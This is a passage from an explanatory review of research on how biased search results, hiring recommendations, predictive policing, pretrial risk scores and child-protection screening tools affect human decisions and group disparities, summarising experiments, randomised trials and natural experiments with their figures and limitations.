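Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, also measured how a society's gender inequality relates to bias in its search results. Their assistants searched Google Images for the word "person" in each country's main language, through connections that appeared to come from that country, and counted the men and women in the first 100 results. The searches covered 37 countries in August 2021 and 52 in November. Results tended to contain more men in countries that scored worse on the World Economic Forum's index of gender inequality. The correlations were 0.47 and 0.50, so inequality accounted for about a quarter of the variation between countries. About 90% of the people in the results were men in Hungary and Turkey,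 compared with about half in Iceland and Finland and 30% in Belgium.

A correlation between countries cannot establish that inequality produced the search results, since countries also differ in language and in how many web pages they have. Vlasceanu and Amodio then ran an experiment, asking 130 Americans about four occupations that few people know, such as peruker (a wig-maker) and lapidary (a gem-cutter). For each occupation, participants saw a made-up page of image results showing either 90% men or equal numbers of men and women. Before and after seeing the page, they said whether a man or a woman was more likely to do the job. They then chose between a male and a female applicant from photographs.

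| Share of answers that favoured a woman | After seeing 90% men | After seeing equal numbers |
|---|---|---|
| More likely to do the job, before the images | About 36% | About 39% |
| More likely to do the job, after the images | 31% | 58% |
| Chosen for the job | About 39% | About 64% |

(The approximate figures are derived from the published test statistics.) The pages full of men did not significantly strengthen the belief that the job was a man's. Most of the gap arose because the balanced pages removed that belief. In a second experiment with 137 people, pages with 90% men did strengthen the belief, and pages with 70% women reversed it. In a third, with 128 people, participants again hired more women after seeing mostly women. The evidence that balanced or female-majority results change people's minds is more consistent than the evidence that male-majority results strengthen an existing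 stereotype.

The unfamiliar occupations make the experiment sensitive but limit how far its results apply to ordinary hiring. Someone who has never heard of perukers has little to go on except the pictures, and can reasonably treat them as evidence about who does the job. The participants also had no CVs to compare. An employer who has worked with nurses or accountants for years has much more information, so a page of images should matter less.

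In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) asked a nationally representative sample of Americans, 423 of whom finished, to search Google for 22 familiar occupations and upload either a picture or a written description of each. A control group searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. Everybody then rated how strongly they associated each occupation with men or women.

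People who searched for images rated occupations as 0.06 more gendered than either of the other groups did, on a scale from 0 (no association with either gender) to 1. The uploaded pictures were 0.42 more gendered than the uploaded texts, so the difference in beliefs was about a seventh of the difference in the material. The effect was larger for some occupations, such as modeling, which people who read about it rated as moderately female and people who looked at pictures rated as nearly twice as strongly female.

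Some occupations employ mostly women or mostly men, so a stronger association is not always a mistake. But Google's images did overstate the share of men on average. Guilbeault and colleagues compared the images with US labour statistics for 685 occupations and found that the average occupation was about 54% male in the statistics and 57% to 58% male in the images.

### Choosing job candidates with biased advice

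Employers often rely on a human reviewer to catch a program's mistakes. In one survey, 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review (University of Washington, 2025). The European Union's AI Act also requires human oversight of some systems, partly to protect fundamental rights.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested how well people review AI hiring recommendations, using 528 online participants. In each trial, a participant had four minutes to pick three of five men to interview for a job. Two candidates were White and two were from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and all four had equally good CVs. The fifth was unqualified, and the researchers discarded the trial if the participant chose him. They also discarded some early trials in which an error had caused candidates to be recommended in the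 wrong proportions. In each of the remaining 1,526 trials, the participant therefore had to pick two candidates from one group and one from the other.

The researchers simulated the advice instead of using a live program, and told participants that it came from an AI system. In some trials the strength of the bias matched what the researchers had measured in three real language models when ranking CVs. In others they reversed its direction or made it absolute. The table gives the percentage of cases that favoured the White candidates:

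| Simulated advice | High-status jobs: advice | High-status jobs: people's choices | Low-status jobs: advice | Low-status jobs: people's choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Realistic bias | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Realistic bias, reversed | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Always favours White candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Always favours the others | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

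With realistic levels of bias, people's choices did not differ significantly from the advice. When the bias was absolute, they resisted it slightly. They followed advice against White candidates about as closely as advice in their favor, so existing prejudice does not fully explain their choices.

The advice probably had more influence than it usually would because the CVs were equal, so participants could use it to break the tie without losing anything. The trial without advice always came first, so the experiment measured how far people follow a biased program while it is advising them. It could not show whether they would stay biased once the advice stopped, though Glickman and Sharot's face experiment did test this.

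In a larger study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. These professionals saw pairs of real people who had earlier done sums or played a game in which they could repay a loan, and chose one person from each pair. The professionals' pay depended on how one of the people they chose had performed. Some decided alone, while others got advice from a conventional prediction model, either a "generic" one that used gender and nationality or a "fair" one that did not. The generic model favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat.

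These professionals mostly relied on their own judgment. Even when the model gave one applicant a much better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although following the model would have earned most of them more. The advice still affected their choices overall. Professionals who decided without a model favoured women over men, those who saw the fair model's advice favoured neither, and those who saw the generic model's advice favoured men. The generic model also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair model did not reduce bias by nationality.

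The researchers told the professionals that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how many points each applicant gained or lost for gender and nationality. The professionals were still no less likely to follow the generic model than the fair one. So a reviewer who often overrules a program can still pass on its bias, because a small influence in the same direction over many decisions changes the totals.

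Advice can make people less likely to choose what it recommends. *Applying XAI to an AI-based system for candidate management to mitigate bias* (2022) reports a German experiment in which participants selected many foreign candidates when they had no advice, and fewer when a program recommended those candidates. The paper attributes this to distrust of algorithms. A program that recommends more minority candidates may therefore not increase their share of interviews.

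### What reduced the effect

Wilson and colleagues asked some participants to take an implicit association test before choosing candidates. The test measures how quickly people pair racial groups with words for high or low status, and some employers use it in bias training. Participants who took it first chose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job about 13% more often. The University of Washington reported this as a 13% drop in bias, but the evidence is weak. None of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, and the researchers did not find that the test made people less likely to follow biased advice.

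People who considered the advice unimportant changed their choices by only 4% on average when it always favoured White men for high-status jobs and others for low-status jobs, but by 49% when it always did the opposite. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people recognise a familiar stereotype more easily than an unfamiliar bias. Hiring experience made no detectable difference.

In *Michael is better than Mehmet*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024) gave 260 participants biased or unbiased hiring recommendations, and about 60% overlooked the bias. Those who noticed it relied on the advice less, according to Wilson and colleagues. They may have been more attentive or more sceptical to begin with, so pointing out the bias to everybody might not have the same effect. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (2024) tested another common proposal, explaining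 each recommendation, and found that explanations did not protect people from wrong advice in a personnel selection task.

More time may help people make fairer choices. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) compared three ways of finding candidates on a real recruitment platform: recruiters searching a CV database, automatic matching, and a combination of the two. The recruiters' lists were fairer by gender than those from automatic matching alone, and more deliberation by recruiters was associated with fairer lists. The study compared existing procedures and was not an experiment, so recruiters may have deliberated longer over some kinds of jobs than others. But it involved real vacancies, and its results are consistent with the suspicion that a four-minute limit encourages people to rely on advice.

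### From one session to a feedback loop

Most of these studies measured people's responses within minutes, and Glickman and Sharot say that nobody knows how long their effect lasts. Guilbeault and colleagues retested participants three days later, using an implicit association test for gender and science. Only the people who had searched for images still showed significantly more bias than the control group. The researchers call these results suggestive because scores on this test were less stable than people's direct ratings. Repeated exposure might have a larger effect than a single session, since bias grew steadily over the 300 trials with faces. The effect might also fade as people see contrary examples in ordinary life.

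Experiments that plant a bias show how people would respond to it, but not how often people encounter such bias. This limitation applies to the experiments with dots, made-up search pages and absolute advice about job candidates. It applies less to the generated pictures of financial managers or to Guilbeault and colleagues' searches, which used a real system's output. Finding out how biased deployed systems' advice usually is requires auditing them.

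Online volunteers may also take advice more readily than people whose job is to decide. The professionals in Italy and Germany followed it much less closely than Wilson and colleagues' participants did. But they also had money at stake and judged applicants who differed in more than race, so comparing the two studies cannot show which difference was responsible. Recruiters' actual decisions would be better evidence, but Aylin Caliskan, a co-author of the American study, told the University of Washington that real hiring data is "almost impossible" to get. Officials who use risk scores have left better records of their decisions, including when they overrode the scores.

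The biggest gap in these experiments is that none trained a new model on the answers of people whom an earlier model had influenced, so none completed a second round of the loop. As a rough calculation, if a model multiplies the bias in its training data by m, and people who use the model take on a fraction k of its bias, one full round multiplies the human bias by m × k. In the face experiment, the model increased the bias from 3.1 points to 15.3, so m was about 5. By the last block, people had taken on about three-quarters of the model's bias, so one round multiplied the human bias by almost 4. If that continued, everybody would soon answer "more sad" nearly every time.

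Other results from the same research suggest that bias can shrink from round to round. With labels that were accurate apart from a small bias, m was only 1. In the dots experiment, k was about 0.08, and it reached 0.2 in a longer version. With those values, each round would carry over at most a fifth of the previous round's bias. People also corrected themselves without help. In the first group of face judges, the share of "more sad" answers fell from 56.7% in the first block to 51.9% in the later ones. Runaway feedback is therefore most plausible where human judgements are inconsistent, people trust the model and they rarely learn whether they were right. Hiring may meet all three conditions, since an employer seldom finds out how a rejected applicant would have done.

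## Randomised trials in public services

Some police forces, courts and child-protection agencies have tested prediction programs on real cases by choosing at random when staff could use them. This is the most direct way to find out whether a system changes the disparity between groups. Suppose officials investigate 30% of reports about group A and 40% of reports about group B when they see a risk score, but 30% and 45% when they do not. If the reports that came with a score were chosen at random, the two sets of reports should otherwise be alike, so the score has narrowed the gap from 15 percentage points to 10. Researchers can measure this effect without knowing why the gap exists.

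An effect on the gap between two groups is harder to measure than an average effect, because the estimate depends on four averages instead of two. If the outcome is equally variable in both groups and the smaller group makes up a share q of the cases, the same precision requires 1/(q(1 − q)) times as many cases. That is four times as many for groups of equal size, and 26 times as many if the smaller group makes up 4%.

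### Algorithm and analyst in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles police tested PredPol's forecasting method in three divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, the program and a human crime analyst both prepared maps with 20 small boxes to patrol. Mohler and colleagues describe how a random draw then decided which map the officers would get. The maps looked the same, and the officers did not know that there were two kinds. They patrolled the boxes when they had time between calls. The trial covered 249 days with the program's maps and 261 with the analysts', counting each division separately and leaving out days when an analyst was absent.

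Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, compared the arrests on the two kinds of day. The table adds up their counts for the three divisions, adjusted for the unequal number of days in one of them:

| | Analysts' maps | Program's maps |
|---|---|---|
| **Arrests in the whole divisions** | 5,470 | 5,325 |
| Black | 41.0% | 40.6% |
| Latino | 45.2% | 46.0% |
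| White | 13.8% | 13.4% |
| **Arrests inside the boxes** | 169 | 326 |
| Black | 48.5% | 55.8% |
| Latino | 39.6% | 34.4% |
| White | 11.8% | 9.8% |

The ethnic shares did not differ significantly, either in the divisions as a whole (p = 0.70) or inside the boxes (p = 0.40). Total arrests did not change significantly in any division.

Officers made about twice as many arrests in the program's boxes as in the analysts', although they spent only 12% more time there. Brantingham and colleagues attribute the difference to the program's greater accuracy, since its boxes contained about twice as much recorded crime. Arrests per recorded crime fell from 14.9% to 8.5% in one division and did not change significantly in the other two (7.0% and 5.6% in one, 10.3% and 10.7% in the other). If officers had mainly been finding minor offences that would otherwise have gone unreported, this ratio would probably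 have risen, because such offences tend to be recorded together with an arrest.

The evidence on ethnic shares is weaker than the p-values suggest. In a rough calculation from the published counts, which compares each division only with itself, the Black share of all arrests was 0.3 percentage points higher on the program's days, with a margin of error of 1.6 points. But few arrests happened inside the boxes, so even if all 157 additional arrests there had been of Black people, their share of all arrests would have risen by less than 2 points. Inside the boxes, the share rose by about 6 points in the same calculation, with a margin of 8, so the data are compatible with anything from a small fall to a rise of 13 points. The true margins are wider because one incident can lead to several arrests and the trial randomised days rather than arrests.

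The trial also compared two ways of targeting patrols, with no untargeted patrols for comparison. The Los Angeles analysts mostly placed their boxes on clusters of recent crimes. If they and the program both sent officers disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods, the trial would not detect the disparity they shared. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison cannot show whether arrests in Los Angeles were biased to begin with.

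They counted only arrests, not stops or searches. They think a hidden increase in stops is unlikely, because the share of stops leading to arrest would have had to fall by just enough to keep total arrests steady. That argument holds for whole divisions but not for the boxes, where arrests did increase and stops may have too.

Brantingham and colleagues disclose that two of the three authors, Brantingham and Mohler, co-founded PredPol and were directors of the company. Three other people who wrote the original report on the trial sat on its advisory board. Brantingham and colleagues do not claim that the result applies to all predictive policing. The program used only reported property crimes, and they write that "pessimism may be warranted" for programs that use arrests, personal information or crimes that police have discretion over.

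### Extra patrols in Pittsburgh

A trial in Pittsburgh compared patrols of predicted hot spots with ordinary policing. Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill (2020), in *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime*, divided each of the city's six police zones into halves. A random draw decided which half was active first, and the halves then alternated weekly for a year from November 2017. Officers received a list of predicted hot spots for homicide, rape, robbery and aggravated assault in the active half only. Those hot spots got 12.9 proactive patrols a week, compared with 1.9 in the hot spots that the researchers withheld from officers.

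The patrolled hot spots had 24 fewer serious violent crimes (25.3% lower) and 25 fewer Black and other non-white victims (39.7% lower). A program can therefore send more police to a group's neighbourhoods and still benefit that group. A count of patrols or arrests would not show this benefit.

Officers made only four arrests during more than 24,000 patrols or in the half-hour after them. Two were for minor drug offences and two followed emergency calls about domestic disturbances. Four arrests are too few to compare by race, but they rule out a large increase in arrests during the patrols. Under department policy, officers were to talk to residents and avoid strict enforcement of minor offences, so the low number of arrests may depend more on what officers did at the hot spots than on how the program chose the locations. Fitzpatrick and colleagues say further studies would be needed to rule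 out other harms from more frequent contact with police.

They also used two forecasting methods to spread patrols more widely. A 12-month average of past crimes picked long-lasting hot spots, which covered 1.8% of the city over the year. A neural network that detected departures from each place's usual level picked temporary ones, which covered 9.0%. Patrols prevented 19 crimes in the long-lasting hot spots and 5 in the temporary ones, so spreading patrols more widely meant preventing fewer crimes.

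### Risk scores for judges

Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which scores arrested people on their risk of missing court or committing a new crime before trial. The PSA uses age and criminal history but not race or gender. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the judge or court commissioner deciding on bail received the scores and a recommendation only if the case number was even.

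Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, analysed 1,891 cases from the first year. Their counts give these shares of people released on a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court without paying anything:

| | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Non-white | 72.7% | 73.7% |
| White | 76.6% | 75.0% |
| Women | 79.1% | 83.8% |
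| Men | 73.6% | 71.8% |

The racial gap shrank by about 3 points and the gender gap grew by about 7, with margins of error of roughly 8 and 9 points. Imai and colleagues call the growth in the gender gap suggestive and see little effect on racial differences.

The final results were similar, according to *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), a summary for the county. The PSA made decisions somewhat harsher for people with high scores. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, for example, 45% received a signature bond when the PSA was available and 58% when it was not. But new crimes, missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly.

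One reason may be that the PSA did not change many decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports that judges agreed with its recommendations only 5.6 percentage points more often when they saw them. That is a net change of about one decision in 18, which leaves little room to widen or narrow a gap. Griffin and colleagues also found that the PSA predicted risk poorly in Dane County, and that bail decisions seemed to affect the behaviour of only about 5% of arrested people. The trial is therefore reassuring about this score in this court, but it is weak evidence about a score that judges follow closely.

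Seeing scores in some cases might also change how a judge decides cases without them, which would make the two sets of decisions more alike. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses simulations based on the Dane County data to show that a trial's estimated effect can depend on how it assigns cases to judges. The PSA trial in Dane County was one of a series, and *Triage Score* (2026) describes another in four Utah counties, where judges made the first decision from files, without a hearing.

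### Risk scores in child protection

The clearest reductions in disparity come from a trial at a child-protection agency in Colorado. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomised social workers' access to a score for 4,681 children whom callers had reported as possible victims of abuse or neglect. The social workers decided in teams which families to investigate. The score, from 1 to 20, predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years, based mainly on the family's earlier contact with the agency.

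Access to the score reduced later hospital admissions for injuries by 29%, from 0.21 to 0.15 per child, without increasing the number of investigations. Grimon and Mills also built an index of harm from several kinds of hospital visit that can indicate maltreatment. Without the score, Black, Hispanic, female and low-income children had higher values on this index than other children, and access to the score reduced these gaps by 50% to 80%. The reduction was not statistically significant for any single gap, but the reductions were jointly significant (p < 0.001).

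Access to the score may have reduced the racial gap in investigations, but the evidence is uncertain because the trial included only 170 Black children. Among children with below-median scores, teams without access were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child than another child, while teams with access investigated both at similar rates. The smallest subgroup in this comparison may have had as few as 23 children. Teams decided for a whole household at once, and each report covered 1.65 children on average, so 23 children represent about 14 decisions. Changing three of those decisions would shift the subgroup's investigation rate by about 20 points. Across all scores, access roughly halved the gap between Black and other children, but this change was not statistically significant.

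Social workers did not simply follow the score, as most participants followed the advice in Wilson and colleagues' hiring experiment. They investigated high-scoring children no more often than before. Their notes suggest that they spent less effort on looking up family history and paid more attention to the new allegation. Grimon and Mills estimate that letting the algorithm decide alone would have created gaps in investigations for Hispanic and low-income children, which the workers avoided. The training data probably contained bias, so the trial shows that a biased score can still reduce disparities if it makes people examine cases more carefully. (The trial was part of a research effort co-led by Rhema Vaithianathan, who developed the tool.)

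A second trial found no such narrowing, but also no evidence that a predictive risk score widened racial disparities in decisions or outcomes. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) covers 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors saw the score alongside the usual records. Foster placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) examines a similar tool in Allegheny County.

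### Which trials can detect a feedback loop

A trial can measure a system's immediate effect correctly and still miss a feedback loop. In Los Angeles, the program's daily updates included crimes recorded on days when officers had used the analyst's map, and the analysts also worked from recent records. Any distortion the program introduced into the records would therefore have influenced both kinds of map.

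For example, suppose a district starts with 10 more patrols a month than its crime justifies. If the police used only the program, this excess would grow by 10% a month and reach 31 patrols after a year. If they used only analysts, it would stay at 10. In a trial that switched between the two from day to day and pooled the records, the excess would grow by about 5% a month and reach 18 on both kinds of day. The trial would find no difference, although using the program alone would have tripled the excess. The feedback loop in Los Angeles was probably weaker, because victims report most burglaries and car thefts, but the trial could not have measured that loop.

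Mohler and colleagues suggest separating the two kinds of day with buffer days, or randomising whole weeks, in case a patrol's deterrent effect lasts into the next day. The Pittsburgh trial alternated by week. Neither buffer days nor weekly randomisation would separate the records. Fitzpatrick and colleagues tried to limit feedback by predicting serious violent crimes, whose reporting depends less on whether police are nearby.

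Online platforms face the same problem when they compare two recommendation programs that learn from the same clicks. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (2023) calls the resulting error symbiosis bias and reports evidence of it in an experiment on a system with millions of users. It argues that a trial should measure the feedback within each program but suppress the feedback between them, for example by training each program only on data from its own users. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) warns that separating the data completely is often infeasible.

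For police, the equivalent would be to assign whole areas to one method for a year or more and keep separate records for each. If the program created a loop, the difference between the two sets of areas should grow over time. Mohler and colleagues randomised days instead because no two areas have the same officers or the same crime problems. A trial by area would also need many areas. There are only 20 ways to divide six areas into two sets of three, so even the most extreme result would have a one-in-20 chance of occurring if the program had no effect. With ten areas, the chance would be one in 252. To isolate the loop, the trial would also need some areas that used the same program without retraining it.

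A feedback loop can also operate through one person's record. The PSA counts earlier convictions and missed court dates, so a bail decision that affects either could raise the person's next score. Imai and colleagues analysed only each person's first arrest during the study, so that one case could not influence another. This simplified the statistics but excluded that loop from the analysis.

Grimon and Mills' design could capture a loop of this kind because each household kept its original assignment if someone reported it again, and the average child appeared in just over two reports. They contrast this with a 2022 child-protection trial by Fitzpatrick and others (not the Pittsburgh team), which randomised again at each new report. An investigation adds to a family's history with the agency, which can raise the family's next score and lead to another investigation. If the tool had strengthened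 this cycle, repeat reports or investigations might have increased. Children in the group with access to the tool instead had about 5% fewer repeat reports, a difference that could be due to chance. This is some evidence against a strong loop for the average family over a year or two, but the trial included too few Black children to test for one by race. It also could not test for a loop through retraining, because the developers had fitted the model to reports from 2010 to 2014.

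## Natural experiments on deployed systems

Most agencies do not randomise. They switch a system on for everybody on the same day, and researchers look for a comparison group that the launch happened to create. The usual method is difference-in-differences. Suppose a lender introduces a score at its northern branches only, and the gap between two groups' approval rates there falls from 20 percentage points to 12. At the southern branches, which have no score, the gap falls from 18 points to 15 over the same period. Something other than the score narrowed the southern gap by 3 points and would presumably have done the same in the north, so the estimated effect of the score is to narrow the gap by 8 − 3 = 5 points.

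The method assumes that both gaps would have followed the same trend without the score. Researchers cannot observe this, but they can check whether the gaps moved together before the launch. Even if the gaps did move together, any other change that affected only the north at the same time, such as a new lending manager, would look like an effect of the score.

### Patrol lists in an unnamed jurisdiction

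The Los Angeles trial compared two ways of choosing patrol boxes, so it could not measure the effect of targeting a place compared with not targeting it. Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, studied that effect in an American jurisdiction of more than a million people, which she agreed not to name. For each day shift, PredPol listed the 24 boxes with the highest predicted crime in each district, and, as in Los Angeles, officers patrolled them between calls.

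Until 20 November 2019, the forecasts used records of aggravated assault, robbery, vehicle theft, car break-ins and calls about gunfire. The police then added burglaries of homes and businesses, so some boxes dropped off the list and others joined it. The list kept its old heading, "All Crimes", and officers had little reason to notice the change. PredPol kept producing the old forecast but sent it to no one. Jabri could therefore compare boxes the old forecast chose before the change, when officers received it, with boxes it chose afterwards, when they did not. She adjusted for each box's usual and recent crime, for changes across the district, and for boxes that also appeared in the new forecast.

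Putting a box on the officers' list for one shift reduced serious crime there by about 2.9 incidents per 1,000 boxes, compared with an average of 9.3. The margin of error is also 2.9, so the true fall could be anywhere from about zero to nearly 6. The fall was 4.8 when the eight surrounding boxes were included, which suggests that crime did not just move to those boxes. Jabri had no record of where officers went, so her figures measure the effect of listing a box. If officers skipped some listed boxes, the effect of a patrol was larger.

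Jabri also found a fall in crime with a second method, which compared boxes that just made the list with boxes that just missed it. She did not have PredPol's risk scores, so she trained a neural network to reproduce its choices. The network was right about 92% of the time, and she dropped the boxes it got wrong.

She then estimated how many arrests officers would have made in the listed boxes if they had not received the list:

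| Arrests per 1,000 boxes, without → with the list | White people | Black people | p-value for the difference in percentage change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious violence, in the box | 0.41 → 0.08 (−82%) | 0.99 → 0.91 (−8%) | 0.085 |
| Serious violence, including surrounding boxes | 0.94 → 0.30 (−68%) | 1.95 → 2.42 (+24%) | 0.019 |
| Serious property crime, in the box | 0.55 → 0.00 (−100%) | 1.27 → 0.38 (−70%) | 0.64 |

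The disparity in arrests for violence grew mainly because police arrested fewer White people. The rise in arrests of Black people in the wider area could easily be due to chance. For traffic incidents, by contrast, arrests of Black people increased, although the increase was only marginally significant. The difference between Black and White people was significant (p = 0.047).

Jabri takes these results as a sign that officers enforce the law more unequally in places they have been told to patrol. This explanation fits the traffic arrests, because officers have a lot of discretion over them. It fits robbery and assault less clearly, because the patrols may have deterred different crimes from the ones that led to arrests of Black people.

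The arrest counts are also very small. With the list, officers arrested about one White person for serious violence per 13,000 boxes, and none for serious property crime. None of the four comparisons between Black and White people would meet the 0.0125 threshold set by the simplest correction for running four tests. The comparison shifts ran from late November to the end of February, so the estimates could be distorted if crime in high-risk boxes changes more in winter than crime elsewhere. The evidence that patrols prevented crime is therefore stronger than the evidence that they widened the racial gap in arrests.

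### How the type of crime changes the feedback

In their simulation of Oakland, Lum and Isaac assumed that patrols would add 20% to recorded crime. Jabri's results suggest that real patrols can raise or lower recorded crime, depending on its type. Serious crimes fell by almost a third. Calls about gunfire rose by 0.5 to 0.6 per 1,000 boxes, which is as large as the average number of such calls in these boxes. This may be because officers heard shots that nobody would otherwise have reported. Recorded traffic incidents rose by 0.8, compared with an average of 1.7, but the increase was only marginally significant.

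A program that learned only from gunfire calls would therefore receive more records from the places it had chosen, and would tend to keep them on its list. The expanded forecast used both gunfire calls and the serious crimes in Jabri's estimate. Adding the two effects gives about 2.3 fewer records per 1,000 listed boxes, so this jurisdiction's patrols probably reduced the evidence for choosing the same places again, which would work against runaway feedback. Jabri did not test whether the later forecasts changed.

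This kind of feedback can still distort the program's predictions. If a box normally has 10 crimes a year and patrols prevent 3, the program records only 7 and may send the officers elsewhere. Crime in the box then returns to 10, so the patrols would move back and forth instead of concentrating in one place.

The program's inputs did not include traffic incidents. If a police force added them, its patrols would generate some of the evidence for sending more patrols, and any racial disparity in traffic enforcement would enter the forecasts too. Jabri concludes that police should choose carefully which crimes a program uses.

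### A score for reports of child neglect

A natural experiment in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, found that a racial gap narrowed. Since August 2016, the county's call screeners, who answer reports of child neglect, have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST). It estimates the risk that a court will remove a child from home within two years and converts it to a score from 1 to 20. The model uses county records, such as those on earlier reports, jail and juvenile probation, but does not use race. Screeners see only the highest score among the children in a household. They and their supervisors then decide whether to investigate.

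For most reports, the score is only advisory. If it is 18 or higher and the household includes a child aged 16 or under, investigation becomes the default, and closing the report requires a supervisor's approval. The investigators who visit the family never see the score.

Rittenhouse and colleagues examined 79,725 neglect reports from January 2010 to September 2019. They compared reports involving at least one Black child with reports involving White but no Black children, before and after the tool's launch. The tool was used for both groups, so this design can only measure whether it affected them differently. The comparison is also valid only if no other change around 2016 affected the gap between the groups. A 2014 state law, for example, widened the definition of child abuse and required more people to report it. The researchers adjusted for the type of allegation and who reported it,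 and found no consistent trend in the gap before the launch.

Reports of abuse provided a better comparison group for removals from home. State law requires the county to investigate every report of abuse, but not every report of neglect, so the score could not affect whether abuse reports were investigated. If something other than the score had narrowed the racial gap in removals, the gap should have narrowed after abuse reports too. The abuse reports serve the same purpose as the lender's southern branches, but their records were available only from 2015.

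| Gap between Black and White children | Before the tool | Change | Change as a share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglect reports investigated | 10.9 points | −3.3 | 31% |
| The same, for similar reports with the same score | 6.4 points | −3.1 | 48% |
| The same, for reports scoring 18 to 20 | 9.2 points | −6.0 | 65% |
| Child removed within three months, before and after | 3.7 points | −1.9 | 51% |
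| Child removed within three months, compared with abuse reports | 3.5 points | −1.7 | 48% |

The reduction was largest among high-scoring reports, where the default usually applied, and it lasted for those reports. The overall gap in investigations fell sharply in the year of the launch but widened again over time. The gaps also became more similar across 29 screeners, which suggests that the tool restrained those who had treated the two groups most differently.

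The evidence on removals is weaker. With abuse reports as the comparison, the margin of error runs from a fall of 3.5 points to a tiny rise. The estimate is also large compared with the change in investigations. If the tool had affected only how many families in each group the county investigated, about half of the affected investigations would have had to end in a removal within three months, but only 9% of investigated reports did. The effect could be larger than the change in numbers alone would suggest because the tool also changed which families the county investigated. For example, replacing a low-risk investigation with a high-risk one can increase removals without changing the number of investigations.

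A smaller gap could also harm children if screeners achieved it by missing serious cases. Rittenhouse and colleagues therefore calculated how often decisions looked wrong afterwards, as a share of all neglect reports:

| Apparent error, before → after the launch | White children | Black children |
|---|---|---|
| No investigation, but a child removed within six months | 1.50% → 1.17% | 3.02% → 2.70% |
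| Investigation, but no child removed within six months | 37.0% → 35.6% | 42.8% → 41.2% |
| Investigation, but no allegation confirmed | 21.7% → 17.8% | 24.8% → 20.2% |

Every rate fell for both groups. For abuse reports, both kinds of unnecessary investigation became more common, so a general trend is unlikely to explain the improvement. Among high-scoring neglect reports, however, the default led to more investigations that did not end in removal. Rittenhouse and colleagues consider these investigations less harmful, because the families may have received useful services.

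Missed removals fell by about 0.3 percentage points in both groups. Because the rate was initially lower among White children, this was a 22% drop for them and an 11% drop for Black children. Black children went from being 2.0 times as likely as White children to be in a case that the county had missed to 2.3 times as likely.

Two of the three authors, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan, built the AFST under contract to the county. They still work with the county and have interests in a data-analytics company. An earlier evaluation by Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, whom the county hired to assess the tool independently, also found a smaller racial gap in investigations. But *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) reports that the same evaluation found the tool may have worsened racial disparities in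 accuracy.

The published estimates are also lower than some the county has cited. In a 2024 review, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services cited a working paper by Rittenhouse and others that put the reduction among the highest-risk reports at 83%. The 2026 article puts it at 65%. The working paper also reported a 73% reduction in the removal gap, though it counted only investigated families.

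### What the critics measured

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) obtained the tool's weights and records of reports from 2010 to 2014. The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* found that a later version of the tool, under the county's current rules, would have labelled 33% of Black households high-risk, compared with 20% of other households.

Part of the difference comes from giving each household the highest score of any child in it. If 15% of children scored 18 or more and siblings' scores were unrelated, a family with three children would have a 39% chance of having at least one child who did. Siblings' scores are usually similar, so the real effect is smaller. Household size did not fully explain the racial gap, because Black households scored higher on average than other households of the same size.

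The audit also criticised variables that record whether someone has ever been in a certain system, such as the county jail. Someone in the household had a jail record in 65% of reports about Black households and 40% of the others. A family cannot erase such a record. When the ACLU retrained the model without these variables, its accuracy hardly changed, as the chance that it ranked a child who was later removed from home above one who was not fell from 73.9% to 73.7%. Among reports with five or more people, the racial gap in recommended investigations fell from 17.4 to 15.6 percentage points.

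These figures describe the tool's output, whereas Rittenhouse and colleagues estimated how decisions changed when people used it, so both findings can be true. Suppose screeners used to investigate 80% of high-scoring reports about Black families and 70% of those about others. If screeners now always follow the default, both rates rise to 100% and the gap among high-scoring reports disappears. But 33% of reports about Black families score high, compared with 20% of reports about others, so the overall investigation rate rises by 6.6 points for Black families (20% of 33%) and 6.0 points for others (30% of 20%). The overall gap therefore widens slightly. In Allegheny the overall gap shrank, partly because the gap also narrowed among lower-scoring reports.

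Cheng and colleagues asked what would happen if the county left the decision to the score. They simulated a rule of investigating every child with a score of 15 or more, which would have led to roughly as many investigations as the county actually carried out:

| Share of reported children investigated | Black | White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
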